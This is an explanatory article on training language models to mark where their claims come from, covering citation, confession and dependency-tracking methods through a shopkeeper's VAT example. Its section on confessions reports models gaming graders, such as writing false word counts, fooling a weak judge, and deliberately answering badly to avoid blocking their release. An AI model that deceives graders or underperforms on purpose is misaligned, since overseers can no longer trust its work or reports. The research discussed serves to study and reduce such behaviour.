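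Sin and colleagues found a less direct way to get similar consistency from agents that gather evidence. In one of their tasks, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent has lifted cups 1 and 3, so the cylinder must be under cup 2 or cup 4, with equal probability. Before each action, the agent writes a line listing the answers it considers possible, such as "Possible: cups 2, 4". It then lifts another cup or gives an answer.

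The software running the task can calculate the exact probability of each answer from the task's rules and what the agent has seen. Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Beliefs (RLVB) compares the agent's action with what a teacher program would do given those probabilities. Lifting another cup scores about 0, while naming cup 4 scores −7.42 even if the cylinder is under it.

The calculation does not use the line the agent wrote, yet the trained agents became much more likely to act on that line. When the evidence was insufficient and their own line still listed several answers, untrained models answered anyway on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and benchmark. After training, they did so on 0.1% to 2.2% of turns. Training raised average accuracy across three models and three benchmarks by 17.1 percentage points, while a similar method that rewarded only the final answer lowered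 it by 1.0 point.

Rewarding the line itself didn't help. When one model was also rewarded for accurate lines, its accuracy stayed about the same on the games it had trained on and fell from 55.5% to 45.8% on a set of simulated household tasks. It also answered almost every time it wrote a line with only one possibility, even if the evidence still allowed several. Rewarding the wording of a mark may therefore not improve a model's behaviour.

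The agents didn't get consistently better at working out what was possible. They gathered more evidence before answering but often misread it, and wrong answers given after sufficient evidence rose from 2–4% of episodes to 10–15%. They also sometimes kept searching when further steps were useless. On the games, the share of episodes that ended without an answer rose from 7% before training to 19% after.

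RLVB works only where software can calculate the probabilities, which rules out most real requests. For training, a developer could build artificial shops, each with a spreadsheet, a bookkeeping program with a VAT setting, and known odds that the takings include VAT. An agent that reported £50,000 without opening the settings would lose reward even when the figure was right. It is uncertain whether the agent would then check the settings in a real shop, but Sin and colleagues found that their agents waited for more evidence on two benchmarks they had not been trained on.

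## Training a model to mark the source of its claims

A reward for asking a question or waiting for evidence applies to a whole reply, but most replies mix several kinds of claim. The shopkeeper's £50,000 depends on a figure from the spreadsheet, a tax rate from memory and a guess about VAT. To teach a model to mark each of these, a developer needs examples or rewards that apply to individual claims. Researchers have trained models this way to make some of these distinctions, but no published method appears to train a model to separate what it read, what it remembered and what it assumed.

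### One answer from the passage, one from memory

In *DisentQA*, an early method, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a model to give two labelled answers to each question, one from a supplied passage and one from memory. They started with questions that people had typed into Google, such as which country borders both Belarus and Romania. Each question came with a passage containing the answer, and they then changed the passage.

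| Passage | Answer from the passage | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original, about Ukraine's borders | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| Altered, with "Brazil" in place of "Ukraine" | Brazil | Ukraine |
| Empty | Unanswerable | Ukraine |
| Random, on another subject | Unanswerable | Ukraine |

The memory answer is the same in every row, so the model should learn that the passage has no bearing on it.

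The largest model, with 11 billion parameters, gave the altered passage's answer 85% of the time after training on all four kinds of passage, compared with 67% for a model trained only on original passages. It also identified 99% of random passages as useless, but only 36% when trained without altered passages. When trained without empty and random passages, the model gave two identical answers to questions with altered passages 92% of the time, compared with 18% after the full training.

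The "from memory" label was less reliable. Answers that came from memory would be equally accurate whatever the passage contained, but the answers with this label were right 31% of the time with no passage, 45% with an altered one and 75% with the original. The model was evidently using the passage for answers it labelled as memory. When an altered passage named Robert Remak instead of Sigmund Freud as the founder of psychoanalysis, the model gave "Austrian neurologist Robert Remak" as both its answer from the passage and its answer from memory.

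The training data probably encouraged this. It used the dataset's correct answer as the memory answer, whether or not the model knew it. A version of the model trained to work without passages answered only 28% of the test questions correctly, so many training examples must have required the model to "remember" something it had never learned. When the original passage was there, the model could easily produce the answer by copying it. The procedure that Brink and colleagues later used for AttriWiki avoids this problem by testing whether a model can recall a fact before labelling it as remembered.

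Altering a passage in this way also works only when the answer is a name. A claim such as "The takings include VAT" would need a different kind of edit.

Some later work trains models to choose the better source without labelling it, so a reader still can't tell which source an answer came from. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to rely on its memory when the supplied text is wrong. When the text was wrong but the model could already answer the question unaided, this improved accuracy by an average of 22.89% over ordinary reinforcement learning.

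### Tags for how a source supports a claim

*GenProve* (Wei, Wang et al., 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to tag every sentence as it writes. Each tag names the source sentence and how the model's sentence relates to it: quotation, compression (a summary) or inference. GPT-4o proposed the tags for the training examples, and human experts checked them.

The researchers scored the tags with F1, counting a tag as correct only if it had the right document, sentence and relation. The trained model scored 51, compared with 33 before training and 43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When only the document had to match, the trained model scored 92, so its mistakes were mostly in the exact sentence or relation. Inference was the hardest relation for models to tag.

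Almost all of the improvement in tagging came from the supervised examples, which alone brought the tag score to 50. The reinforcement learning that followed rewarded both the tags and the answer's similarity to a reference answer. Removing the similarity reward raised the tag score to 60 but made the answers much worse, so a reward for tags needs a separate check on the answers.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, applied the same three relations to an agent that answers questions about images with tools such as a text reader and a calculator. Each sentence in the agent's answer must point to the tool result that supports it. The reward has the form

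answer correct (0 or 1) × all tags valid (0 or 1) × (a constant + a bonus for citing more of the tool calls)

One invalid tag reduces the reward to zero, even if the answer is right. Supervised training gave a tag score of 70.7, and reinforcement learning raised it to 90.5. Answer accuracy rose from 73.6% to 78.2%, and the agent made 14% fewer tool calls, presumably because the bonus favours calls that end up supporting a claim. The scores aren't comparable with GenProve's because the tasks and sources differ.

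Neither system has a tag for memory or for an assumption. Wei and colleagues took their relations from an earlier scheme that also had an "other" category, which they dropped because it was rare and too vague to train on. TRACER rejects any answer containing a sentence without a source. If the shopkeeper's agent wrote "I've assumed the takings include VAT", the whole reply would get no reward, because no tool result supports that sentence. The agent would get a higher reward if it left the sentence out, or if it tagged the assumption as an inference from the spreadsheet and the checker accepted it. This reward, used unchanged on requests with missing information, would train the model to make assumptions without stating them.

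### Removing the text to test a citation

People or expensive models usually have to write the examples for citation training. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, replaced part of that work with a calculation that the model can do itself. If a claim depends on the cited text, the claim should become less likely when that text is removed, and should stay likely when everything else is removed. The reward for a citation combines the two tests:

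log P(claim, given only the cited text) − log P(claim, given everything except the cited text)

Suppose the shopkeeper's spreadsheet contains a row giving October takings of £60,000 and a note that all figures include VAT. The assistant writes "the takings include VAT" and has to cite either the row or the note. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Text the model can see | Probability of writing "the takings include VAT" |
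|---|---|
| The row and the note | 0.80 |
| Only the note | 0.90 |
| Only the row | 0.20 |

Citing the note earns log(0.90 ÷ 0.20), or about 1.50. Citing the row inverts the fraction and earns about −1.50. The model can therefore learn to cite the note rather than the row without anyone labelling the note as the right source.

Chuang and colleagues sampled ten candidate citations for each statement in a model's answers and kept the one with the highest reward. In one summary of a government report, the model first cited an irrelevant sentence and missed a relevant one. The candidate that cited all three correct sentences earned a reward of 0.578, compared with 0.547 for the original. The researchers then used 2,000 documents with questions to train the model to prefer the better citations. On a benchmark of long documents, its citation score rose from 73.8 to 77.9, and to 79.1 when they again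 picked the best of several candidates from the trained model.

The best candidate citations tended to be slightly longer than the rejected ones. On one dataset, a model trained directly on them learned to cite more text, which lowered its score from 64.1 to 60.5. Padding the shorter rejected citations with random nearby sentences, so that length no longer distinguished good citations from bad, raised the score to 71.5. A model trained to mark assumptions could similarly learn to add more marks if the better examples always contained more of them.

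Like other tests that remove text, this one fails when the model can already state the fact without the text, so a correct citation of the government's page for the 20% VAT rate would get almost no reward. An assumption would also score close to zero, because it doesn't depend much on any sentence in the spreadsheet. A low reward could therefore mean that a claim is a remembered fact, an assumption, or a fact that the document repeats. Trinh and colleagues name SelfCite's reward as one that this overlap can distort.

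The benchmark doesn't reveal the problem, because GPT-4o scores each citation by whether the cited text supports the statement. A passage can support a claim that the model took from memory, and Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measure how often this happens in *Cited but Unused*. They took questions that models had answered with a number that appeared in the retrieved passages, usually a date, changed the number throughout the passages, and asked again. A model that repeated the original number must have taken it from memory. Across six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of such claims came from memory. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation, although the number no longer appeared in any passage.

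Abbas and colleagues also tested whether several scores could identify the claims that came from memory. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the two halves of SelfCite's reward averaged 0.59 and 0.67. The best scores, which compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages, averaged 0.79. Even these scores were too inaccurate for flagging individual claims, because claims from memory were so rare that most flags would have been false alarms. The scores mainly detected whether the model knew the number, but a model that knew it could still give the altered passage's number instead. One model did this for 191 of the 220 numbers it could produce unaided.

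### An honest report after the answer

Another approach leaves the answer unchanged and trains the model to write a separate report about it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained this way. After the model answers, a system message asks for a "confession" with three parts: the instructions and goals the answer should have met, an analysis of whether it met each one, and any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.

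A separate reward model scores only the confession, and only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a task can keep the reward for cheating and get another for admitting it. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote false word counts after its sentences to fool the grader, then confessed that the sentences didn't meet the requirement.

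Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty should usually be the easiest way to earn this reward. A model that rigged a test can show how it did so, which the judge can easily check. In one experiment, OpenAI trained a model's answers and confessions against the same weak judge. The model learned to fool the judge about its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly every violation.

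Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong. If the model broke instructions in half of the cases, it would have concealed or missed about one violation in eleven.

Almost all the misses occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its own mistake. This is a serious limitation for marking assumptions, since an assistant that never detected the question about VAT can't report what it assumed. A judge can easily check "I assumed the takings include VAT" against the spreadsheet, but a report that lists no assumptions is harder to verify because the judge has to find any missing ones itself.

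The confession also covers assumptions made in good faith. An assistant that guessed about VAT broke no instruction, so the guess belongs among the ambiguities and judgement calls, and the reward depends partly on how completely the model lists these. But the published tests measure whether the model admits to specific bad behaviour. In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues counted a confession as fully successful only if it named an objective that the behaviour had caused the model to fail. They put a confession in a lower category if it mentioned the behaviour only under uncertainties. The results therefore don't show how often the model reports an innocent assumption.

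Barak and colleagues found that training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because even the untrained model rarely accused itself falsely. When it had behaved badly, training made it much more likely to admit a specific failure instead of expressing doubt. The exception was a test in which models had a reason to answer badly on purpose, since a score above 50% would supposedly block their release. In many borderline cases, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't give that reason. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer honestly only the questions on the form. Asking for "premises you adopted that neither the user nor the documents supplied" might work better for assumptions than asking for uncertainties in general.

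A model may have an advantage over an outside judge in reporting on its own answer, because it can draw on what happened internally while it answered. Afendulev and colleagues found that reports about context and memory depend on a trace of this internal processing. Barak and colleagues had not yet tested whether a model confesses more accurately about its own work than about another model's.

A confession doesn't help a shopkeeper who sees only the main answer. The developer could show the confession's list of assumptions beside the answer, but should be careful about using that list to lower the answer's reward, because doing so would give the model an incentive to leave assumptions out.

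### Moving the same claim between sources

A training set for the full behaviour could combine parts of these methods. The same claim would appear in a document, in the model's memory or in neither, and the correct mark would change accordingly. The design below is an untested illustration.

The developer invents several thousand lamp shops. All are registered for VAT and sell only standard-rated goods, so the only open question is whether their takings include VAT. The developer can put the answer in a new spreadsheet, but the model has no memory of an invented shop before it is trained on one. The developer therefore fine-tunes the model on bookkeepers' notes about some of the shops, much as Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned models on cybersecurity documents to put known facts into their parameters.

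Next, the developer asks the model whether each of those shops' takings include VAT, without showing it any documents, and keeps only the shops for which it answers correctly. Some of the notes must say that takings exclude VAT. Otherwise a model that always answered "include" would be right about every shop, even if it had learned nothing from the notes.

The model then receives a request for October revenue without VAT from a shop with takings of £60,000:

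| Where the premise is | Column heading | Shop in the notes? | Correct mark beside £50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | Takings inc VAT | No | Your spreadsheet gives takings including VAT. |
| Memory | Takings | Yes | I recall that this shop's takings include VAT, but nothing here confirms it. |
| Neither | Takings | No | I've assumed the takings include VAT. |
| Spreadsheet and memory | Takings inc VAT | Yes | Your spreadsheet gives takings including VAT. |

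In the last case, the model may have relied on its memory. The mark should still point to the spreadsheet, because the shopkeeper can check the claim there. The wording describes what the spreadsheet contains, not how the model reached its answer.

The developer first fine-tunes the model on examples with the correct marks. Reinforcement learning can follow, with a program that checks both the figure and the mark. The program has a record of where it put the premise, so no judge is needed to infer what the model assumed. It can also catch a missing mark, which is the hardest case for an ordinary confession judge.

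Some training examples should have sources that disagree. If the spreadsheet's heading is "Takings ex VAT" but the notes say that this shop's takings include VAT, the model should answer £60,000, cite the spreadsheet and mention the conflict. Abbas and colleagues found that the largest model they tested sometimes did this without being trained to. In about a quarter of its records, it reported the altered number, gave the one it remembered and flagged the source as apparently wrong.

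Several shortcuts could ruin the data:

- **Leaks elsewhere in the file.** Abbas and colleagues at first changed numbers in the text of passages but not in their titles, which roughly doubled the apparent rate of answers from memory. In the spreadsheet, a "VAT due" column showing £10,000 would reveal that the takings include VAT even if the heading didn't.
- **Cues in the wording.** If VAT appeared only in spreadsheets that settled the question, the model could learn to cite any file that mentions it. Some of the silent spreadsheets should therefore include a VAT registration number.
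- **Cues in the names.** The developer should assign shops to the notes at random, so that the model can't tell remembered shops from new ones by what they are called.
- **Repeated shops.** A model that repeatedly trains on "I've assumed" for the same shop may come to remember that the shop's takings include VAT, and the mark would then be wrong. Each unfamiliar shop should appear only once, and the test should use shops that the model hasn't seen in this stage of training.

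Suppose a test has equal numbers of cases with the premise in the spreadsheet, in memory and in neither. A model that always writes "I've assumed" marks 33% of them correctly. A model that reads the headings perfectly but guesses between memory and assumption gets 67%. Only a score clearly above 67% would show that the model can tell a remembered premise from one it has just adopted.

Even a perfect score would leave much untested. The model may handle a fact planted by fine-tuning on a few notes differently from one that appeared thousands of times in its original training, such as the 20% rate. The developer also chose the open premise in advance, so the test wouldn't show whether the model can find the important gaps in an ordinary request. And the model might learn only a rule about VAT headings, which the developer could check by testing it on a premise that never appeared in training,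 such as whether the takings are before or after refunds.

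## Keeping the mark when work is passed on or an assumption fails

An assistant can mark an assumption correctly and then drop the mark when it passes the work on. Suppose the shopkeeper's assistant reports that October revenue was £50,000, assuming the takings include VAT, and then writes a summary for a second assistant that will prepare the VAT return. If the summary gives only the £50,000, the second assistant has no reason to doubt it.

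A summary can keep the premise but lose the mark. If it reads "October takings: £60,000 including VAT", the premise now appears in the second assistant's context and is, by definition, a given fact. The second assistant could then mark every claim correctly and still tell the shopkeeper that the records show that takings include VAT.

Even a perfect summary doesn't help if the assumption turns out to be wrong and nobody traces its effects. Correcting the £50,000 doesn't correct the VAT return, payment and cash forecast that used it. The same problem occurs within a single long task, but there the agent may still have the assumption in its context.

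### How a guess comes to look established

The best evidence on handoffs concerns guesses made by other people. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) gave models sets of five web pages about invented subjects. In one case, every page gives 1204 as the founding year of a town called Veramoor. The pages cite one another, and the citations lead back to a single anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. Because the town doesn't exist, no model could know the date from training.

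The benchmark has 100 such cases in 20 subject areas. It also has 96 matched controls, in which at least two independent primary records support the same claim. The prompt asked for an answer and how well established it was, and a second model judged whether the reply presented the claim as established. Jiao and colleagues call it laundering when a model presents a claim as established even though it depends on one weak origin.

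Seven of the twelve models laundered between 29% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 96% (GPT-4o-mini) of the weak cases. The other five (GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models) laundered at most 5%. They also accepted 79% to 100% of the controls, so they weren't rejecting every claim. When the six worst models labeled a weak claim as established, 79% of their answers cited agreement between several sources.

A model could have a low rate without tracing the citations, because the text of the original page also showed that the page was weak. Jiao and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of cases in which every page used the same neutral wording. The two cases in each pair differed only in two citation links, which determined whether the pages depended on one origin or two. The table shows how many claims some of the models called established.

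| Model | One shared origin | Two independent origins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 |

Of the twelve models, only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus responded decisively when only the links changed. Some of the others could trace the links when asked. GPT-4.1 correctly identified the single origin in 91 of the 100 cases, but in its ordinary answers it called 89 of those 100 claims established. The researchers collected the answers in June and July 2026, so the newest models may do better.

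### Attaching a verdict to the summary

A model that can judge a source but doesn't use that judgement in its answers is likely to leave it out of its summaries too. Jiao and colleagues tested this with four older OpenAI models. Each model read the pages, wrote a briefing, and then answered the question from the briefing alone. Each also recorded a verdict on the evidence in a **typed field**, a labelled slot in a data record with a fixed set of options. The researchers then repeated the test with a verdict attached to the briefing.

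| Model | Weak cases it judged correctly | Called established, prose only | Called established, own verdict attached | Called established, Claude Opus's briefing and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-4o judged 97 of the 100 weak cases correctly when asked directly. When given only its own prose summary, it described the claim as established in 76 of 100 answers. When its own verdict was attached to the summary, it did so in 3.

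Jiao and colleagues conclude that the judgement is "lost in the handoff, not in the model". This slightly overstates the handoff's effect, because GPT-4o also called 72 of the claims established when it answered with the pages available. Most of its loss apparently occurs whenever it writes ordinary prose, with or without a handoff. For GPT-4.1, the handoff did raise the number of claims called established, from 62 to 78.

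The answers followed the attached verdict almost exactly, whether it was right or wrong. GPT-4.1 misjudged eight cases and then called eight claims established, while GPT-4o-mini misjudged 77 and called 73 established. To confirm this, the researchers used verdicts from a deliberately weak model, which had wrongly classed 41 of the weak cases as having independent sources. The four answering models called the claim established in 159 of the 164 answers that came with a wrong verdict and in none of the 236 that came with a right one.

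The answering models had no pages to check the verdict against, and they followed it even when their own briefing contradicted it. Developers should therefore test the verdict-writing model most carefully. It needn't be expensive, since GPT-5 mini's verdicts worked as well as Claude Opus's.

A fixed English sentence filled in by software worked as well as a structured record. Across the four models, none of the 400 answers treated a weak claim as established, and all 384 answers on the controls accepted the claim. Claude Opus also wrote free-form briefings, with instructions to explain how well the evidence supported the claim. With these briefings, the answering models again treated no weak claim as established, but they accepted only 344 of the 384 controls because the prose added unnecessary qualifications.

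Each handoff carried a single claim, and Jiao and colleagues did not test reports with several. The verdicts also concerned other people's evidence, not premises that the model itself had adopted. A summary of the shop's October would need an entry for each claim:

| Claim | Kind | Source or basis |
|---|---|---|
| The takings were £60,000 | Given fact | Spreadsheet, October row |
| The standard rate is 20% | Background knowledge | Recalled, not looked up |
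| The takings include VAT | Working assumption | None |
| Every sale was standard-rated | Working assumption | None |
| Revenue without VAT was £50,000 | Inference | The four claims above |
| VAT on the sales was £10,000 | Inference | The takings and the revenue figure |
| The shop should set aside £10,000 | Inference | The VAT figure |

If the whole summary had one label, the second assistant couldn't tell that the takings came from a spreadsheet while their VAT treatment was a guess. Separate entries also let software stop any assistant from changing "working assumption" to "given fact" without adding a source.

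### Withdrawing a conclusion along with its premise

The last column of that table is a simple dependency record. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a **truth maintenance system**, a program that maintains such records. When another part of the software draws a conclusion, the system stores it with its justification, meaning the claims it depends on. Every claim is either "in" (currently believed) or "out" (not believed).

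Suppose the shopkeeper withdraws the premise that the takings include VAT. The £50,000 figure depends on that premise and three other claims, so it goes out. The £10,000 of VAT depended on the £50,000, so it goes out too, followed by the advice to set aside £10,000. The takings, the 20% rate and the assumption that every sale was standard-rated stay in. The program gets this result by following stored links, without using any information about how VAT works.

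A withdrawn claim isn't necessarily false. If the shopkeeper says only that the assistant shouldn't assume the takings include VAT, the assistant no longer has a revenue figure. It can't switch to £60,000 until it has the new premise that the takings exclude VAT.

A conclusion can also have more than one justification. If the shop's bookkeeping program separately reports October sales of £50,000 net of VAT, the assistant can drop its assumption about the spreadsheet and keep the figure.

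Doyle's design holds one consistent set of beliefs at a time. To compare two cases, the software has to withdraw one assumption, adopt the other and relabel everything affected. De Kleer (1986) avoided this in *An Assumption-based TMS* by labelling each claim with every set of assumptions under which it holds. He had worked on programs that find faults in electronic circuits. Such a program starts by assuming that every component works, then has to work out which of those assumptions is wrong.

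In the shop example, the labels would be:

| Claim | Assumptions under which it holds |
|---|---|
| Revenue was £50,000 | The takings include VAT, and every sale was standard-rated |
| Revenue was £60,000 | The takings exclude VAT |
| VAT on the sales was £10,000 | The takings include VAT, and every sale was standard-rated |
| VAT on the sales was £12,000 | The takings exclude VAT, and every sale was standard-rated |

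The system also records that the takings can't both include and exclude VAT, so it never combines those two assumptions. De Kleer calls such a set a "nogood". The £60,000 depends only on the assumption that the takings exclude VAT, because then they equal the revenue whatever rates applied. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of methods for revising beliefs, lists finding the smallest sets of assumptions that support a conclusion among the advantages of de Kleer's approach.

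The table works as a stored conditional answer. The assistant can report both revenue figures while it waits for the shopkeeper's reply, then use the rows whose conditions hold, without recalculating or withdrawing anything. The drawback is the number of possible combinations, which exceeds a million for 20 assumptions with two options each. De Kleer recommends the design for tasks where a program must explore a reasonable fraction of the possible solutions. That fits accounts with one or two open questions. An agent that makes 20 assumptions, nearly all of them right, would probably do better with Doyle's version.

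### Dependency records in agent memory

Several groups revived these ideas in 2026 for agents that keep notes between sessions, usually called the agent's memory. A note that was true when the agent wrote it can be misleading by the time the agent reads it.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, studied agents that publish software and other items. In one of their simulated histories, an agent checks a library and records that it passed. The library uses a model signed with a certain key. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that the key is no longer valid, but names only the key. A later request to publish names only the library. When the agent searches its memory for the library, it finds the old pass and nothing about the key.

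Their system, Tether, adds a field to each stored verdict that lists the exact versions of the items the verdict depends on. A model fills in this field when it records the verdict, while it still has the relevant documents. Before the agent reads its memory, a program follows these links through the whole store. If anything along the chain has failed or has a newer version, the program shows the verdict as unsettled. The agent never sees the links, only that it has no valid result, so it checks the item again.

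With ordinary notes, GPT-6 Luna published 62% of the items that were failing because of something they depended on. With Tether it published 4 of 1,364, or 0.3%, and it made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Discarding every stored verdict after any failure was just as safe but took 32% more checks than Tether. When the researchers instead showed the agent the related records and let it work out the consequences, it made somewhat fewer checks but published 2.6% of the failing items.

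Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026, in *PACMI*), a largely overlapping team, built a system for facts that go out of date. It gives each memory one of four states: active, needs verification, historical only, or superseded. If a user had planned to stay at a hotel that has since sold out, the old note about the hotel becomes superseded, a claim that relied on the note needs verification, and a decision that used the claim becomes historical only.

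PACMI never deletes the old text, because people also ask about the past. If the shopkeeper wants to know what revenue figure the assistant first reported for October, the right answer is £50,000, even though that figure was wrong. PACMI answered all the historical questions correctly, while a rival method that rewrote old notes in place got 42% of them right.

On 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the best rival made 29. It is unclear how much of this lead came from following dependencies, because PACMI made 11 errors without that step and the difference from 3 was not statistically significant (p = 0.0574). Removing a separate check for outdated premises in the user's question lowered accuracy far more, from 99% to 83%. Each case had only six old memories, and the answering model saw five entries, which nearly always included the new evidence. The model could often work out the consequences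 unaided, which may explain why following dependencies mattered so much more in Tether's longer histories.

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to long conversations. A model classifies each message as one or more of eight operations, such as observing, hypothesising, undermining or revising. Hypothesising is the closest to adopting a working assumption. An ordinary program then updates a map of what each claim depends on and whether it still stands. The program uses this map to check each new statement, and flags it if any claim it depends on, directly or indirectly, no longer stands.

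In one scripted conversation, a team chooses a technology for shared editing based on three assumptions about how people will use it. When one assumption fails, the program should flag the technology choice but leave a separate decision about access rights alone.

He and colleagues tested the system on ReviseQA, in which the facts behind a conclusion change seven times and the model must judge after each change whether the conclusion still holds. GPT-4o got all seven right in 16% of cases when it read the raw text, 24% when a search supplied the relevant statements, and 35% with the verifier. Another test used questions that required linking several facts from a stream in which over a third of the facts were later replaced. Five models scored 4% to 13% with search and 64% to 74% with the verifier. On long everyday conversations, the verifier helped when someone had revised a relevant premise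 (0.249 compared with 0.202 for search) but made no clear difference when nobody had.

On 64 cases with known dependencies, the program found exactly the affected claims in 13 cases when it followed the links for one step, and in all 64 when it followed them to the end. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when it read the short chain of reasoning, and 61 when it read the full case file of about 51,000 tokens. A capable model can evidently trace dependencies itself if someone has already written them down, but the program does so predictably and with almost no compute.

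### Whether models keep a conclusion that still has support

Without a dependency record, a model has to infer what a withdrawn premise affects. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested this on ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

In their simplest task, a model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. In one example, candidate B has both priority and the highest score (9, compared with 7 and 5), and the model chooses B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. B is still the right choice because of its score. In half the cases, a different candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

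The models answered every question correctly before the withdrawal. Afterwards they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same. Letting them reason briefly before answering raised the latter figure to 74.5%. Without reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B was right in 91% of the cases where the answer should stay the same, and Qwen3 14B in 17%.

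Some of the errors may come from the wording, because withdrawing B's priority can sound like a hint not to choose B. In some of the written reasoning, the model left B out of the comparison. However, two sets of logic problems showed a similar weakness. A set about tracking changing situations did not, since models did slightly worse there when the answer should change.

For answers that should stay the same, telling the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points on average. Fine-tuning on the same kind of problem raised it by 32 to 53 points, depending on the problem set. Training on the candidate task alone added just 2 to 6 points on the other sets, so the models may have learned the patterns of each task more than a general habit of reconsidering the evidence.

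A shopkeeper's assistant with this weakness could drop the £50,000 figure when the shopkeeper withdraws a remark about VAT, even if the bookkeeping program also reports it. This is usually less harmful than keeping a figure that is no longer supported, but the assistant may replace the sound figure with a wrong one.

A dependency record can cause the same mistake if it doesn't separate alternative justifications. *AutoResearch* (Kumar, Lagun and colleagues, 2026) presents a ledger for research agents that stores each claim with the sets of evidence sufficient to support it, much like de Kleer's labels. On artificial cases with complete records, the ledger withdrew exactly the claims that had lost their support. A simpler method that flagged everything downstream of a failed result also withdrew 30.3% of the claims that still had another sufficient basis.

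Tether stores only one list of dependencies for each verdict, so it too would withdraw a verdict even if it had a second, independent basis. This does little harm because the agent only has to check the item again. An agent that can't repeat the check might lose a sound conclusion.

### Premises missing from the record

All of these systems need a record of what depends on what, and in practice a language model usually has to write it. PACMI's developers instead supplied the links themselves. He et al. guarantee that their program finds every affected claim, but only among the dependencies in its map.

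Tether shows how much an incomplete record matters. In a separate test, the user sometimes described the dependencies in a different session from the one in which the agent checked the items:

| When the user described the dependencies | Dependencies recorded | Items published despite an upstream failure |
|---|---|---|
| In the same session as the check | 100% | 0.6% |
| In an earlier session | 84% | 9.4% |
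| In a later session | 66% | 22.1% |

The agent published 1 of 370 failing items when every link in the chain was present, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. A weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, published 30% of the items with upstream failures even when the user described everything in one session. It published about half of these because a link was missing and the rest because it had never recorded the failure.

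Small omissions add up because a withdrawal has to pass through every link. The advice to set aside £10,000 is three links away from the assumption about the takings. If the assistant has a 5% chance of omitting each link, the advice has a 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, chance of wrongly surviving. In Kumar and colleagues' artificial cases, deleting 5% of the dependencies let 17.2% of the invalid statements survive. The ledger reports no error when a dependency is missing, since it can check only the links it has.

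Adding 10% false links to Kumar and colleagues' ledger let 23.4% of the invalid statements survive, because a false link can look like an alternative justification. In Tether, which has no alternative justifications, false links led only to unnecessary checks.

Silent assumptions are the hardest to handle. If the assistant never noticed that it had assumed every sale was standard-rated, it won't have listed that premise for the £50,000. When the shopkeeper later mentions selling children's clothes, which are zero-rated, the program will have no premise to withdraw. Logging the calculation automatically wouldn't help, since a log of 60,000 ÷ 1.2 contains the two numbers but not the reasons for dividing all the takings by 1.2. Adding the links afterwards is also unreliable, as AssumptionMiner's attempts to connect assumptions to lines of code showed.

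*TRACE* (2026) describes a partial remedy that doesn't depend on links written in advance. When a new observation arrives, one step searches broadly for earlier statements it might undermine. A second step checks the original observations to see whether each of those statements could still be current. A confirmed change of destination can invalidate a recommendation that depended on the old one, but a later discussion of train travel doesn't invalidate an itinerary just because the topics overlap. A search like this might connect the children's clothes to the £50,000 without a stored link, provided that the model had access to the fact that the clothes were zero-rated.

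A developer could use stored links to withdraw dependent figures at once and a search to look for any the links missed. Wang and colleagues, who built Tether, recommend that the agent still verify everything when even one missed dependency would be unacceptable. For the VAT return, the agent would go back to the spreadsheet and confirm the VAT treatment before submitting, whatever its notes contain.

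If the agent has already submitted the return, retracting the £50,000 figure in its memory won't correct the return. The agent should therefore record its actions as well as its conclusions, so that if the assumption fails, the shopkeeper gets a list that includes the return, the payment and anyone who received the old figure.

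## Checking that the marks are accurate and useful

Suppose a developer has trained the shopkeeper's assistant to mark its assumptions and must decide whether to release it. The model may have learned to write "I've assumed" without learning when the phrase is needed, and reading a few good replies won't show whether it has. The four-step test below checks for this problem. All the numbers in its worked example are invented.

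### Step one: plant assumptions and count the marks

The tester writes 150 requests and leaves two details out of each. For each detail, the tester works out the answer under two reasonable values and leaves the detail out only if the two answers differ in a way that would matter to the user. This gives 300 planted material assumptions. For example, a grocer's spreadsheet might not show whether takings include VAT or how much of the stock was zero-rated.

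The assistant answers all 150 requests and makes 240 marks, of which 180 correctly name a planted assumption.

- Precision, the share of marks that are correct, is 180 ÷ 240 = 0.75.
- Recall, the share of planted assumptions that the assistant marked, is 180 ÷ 300 = 0.60.
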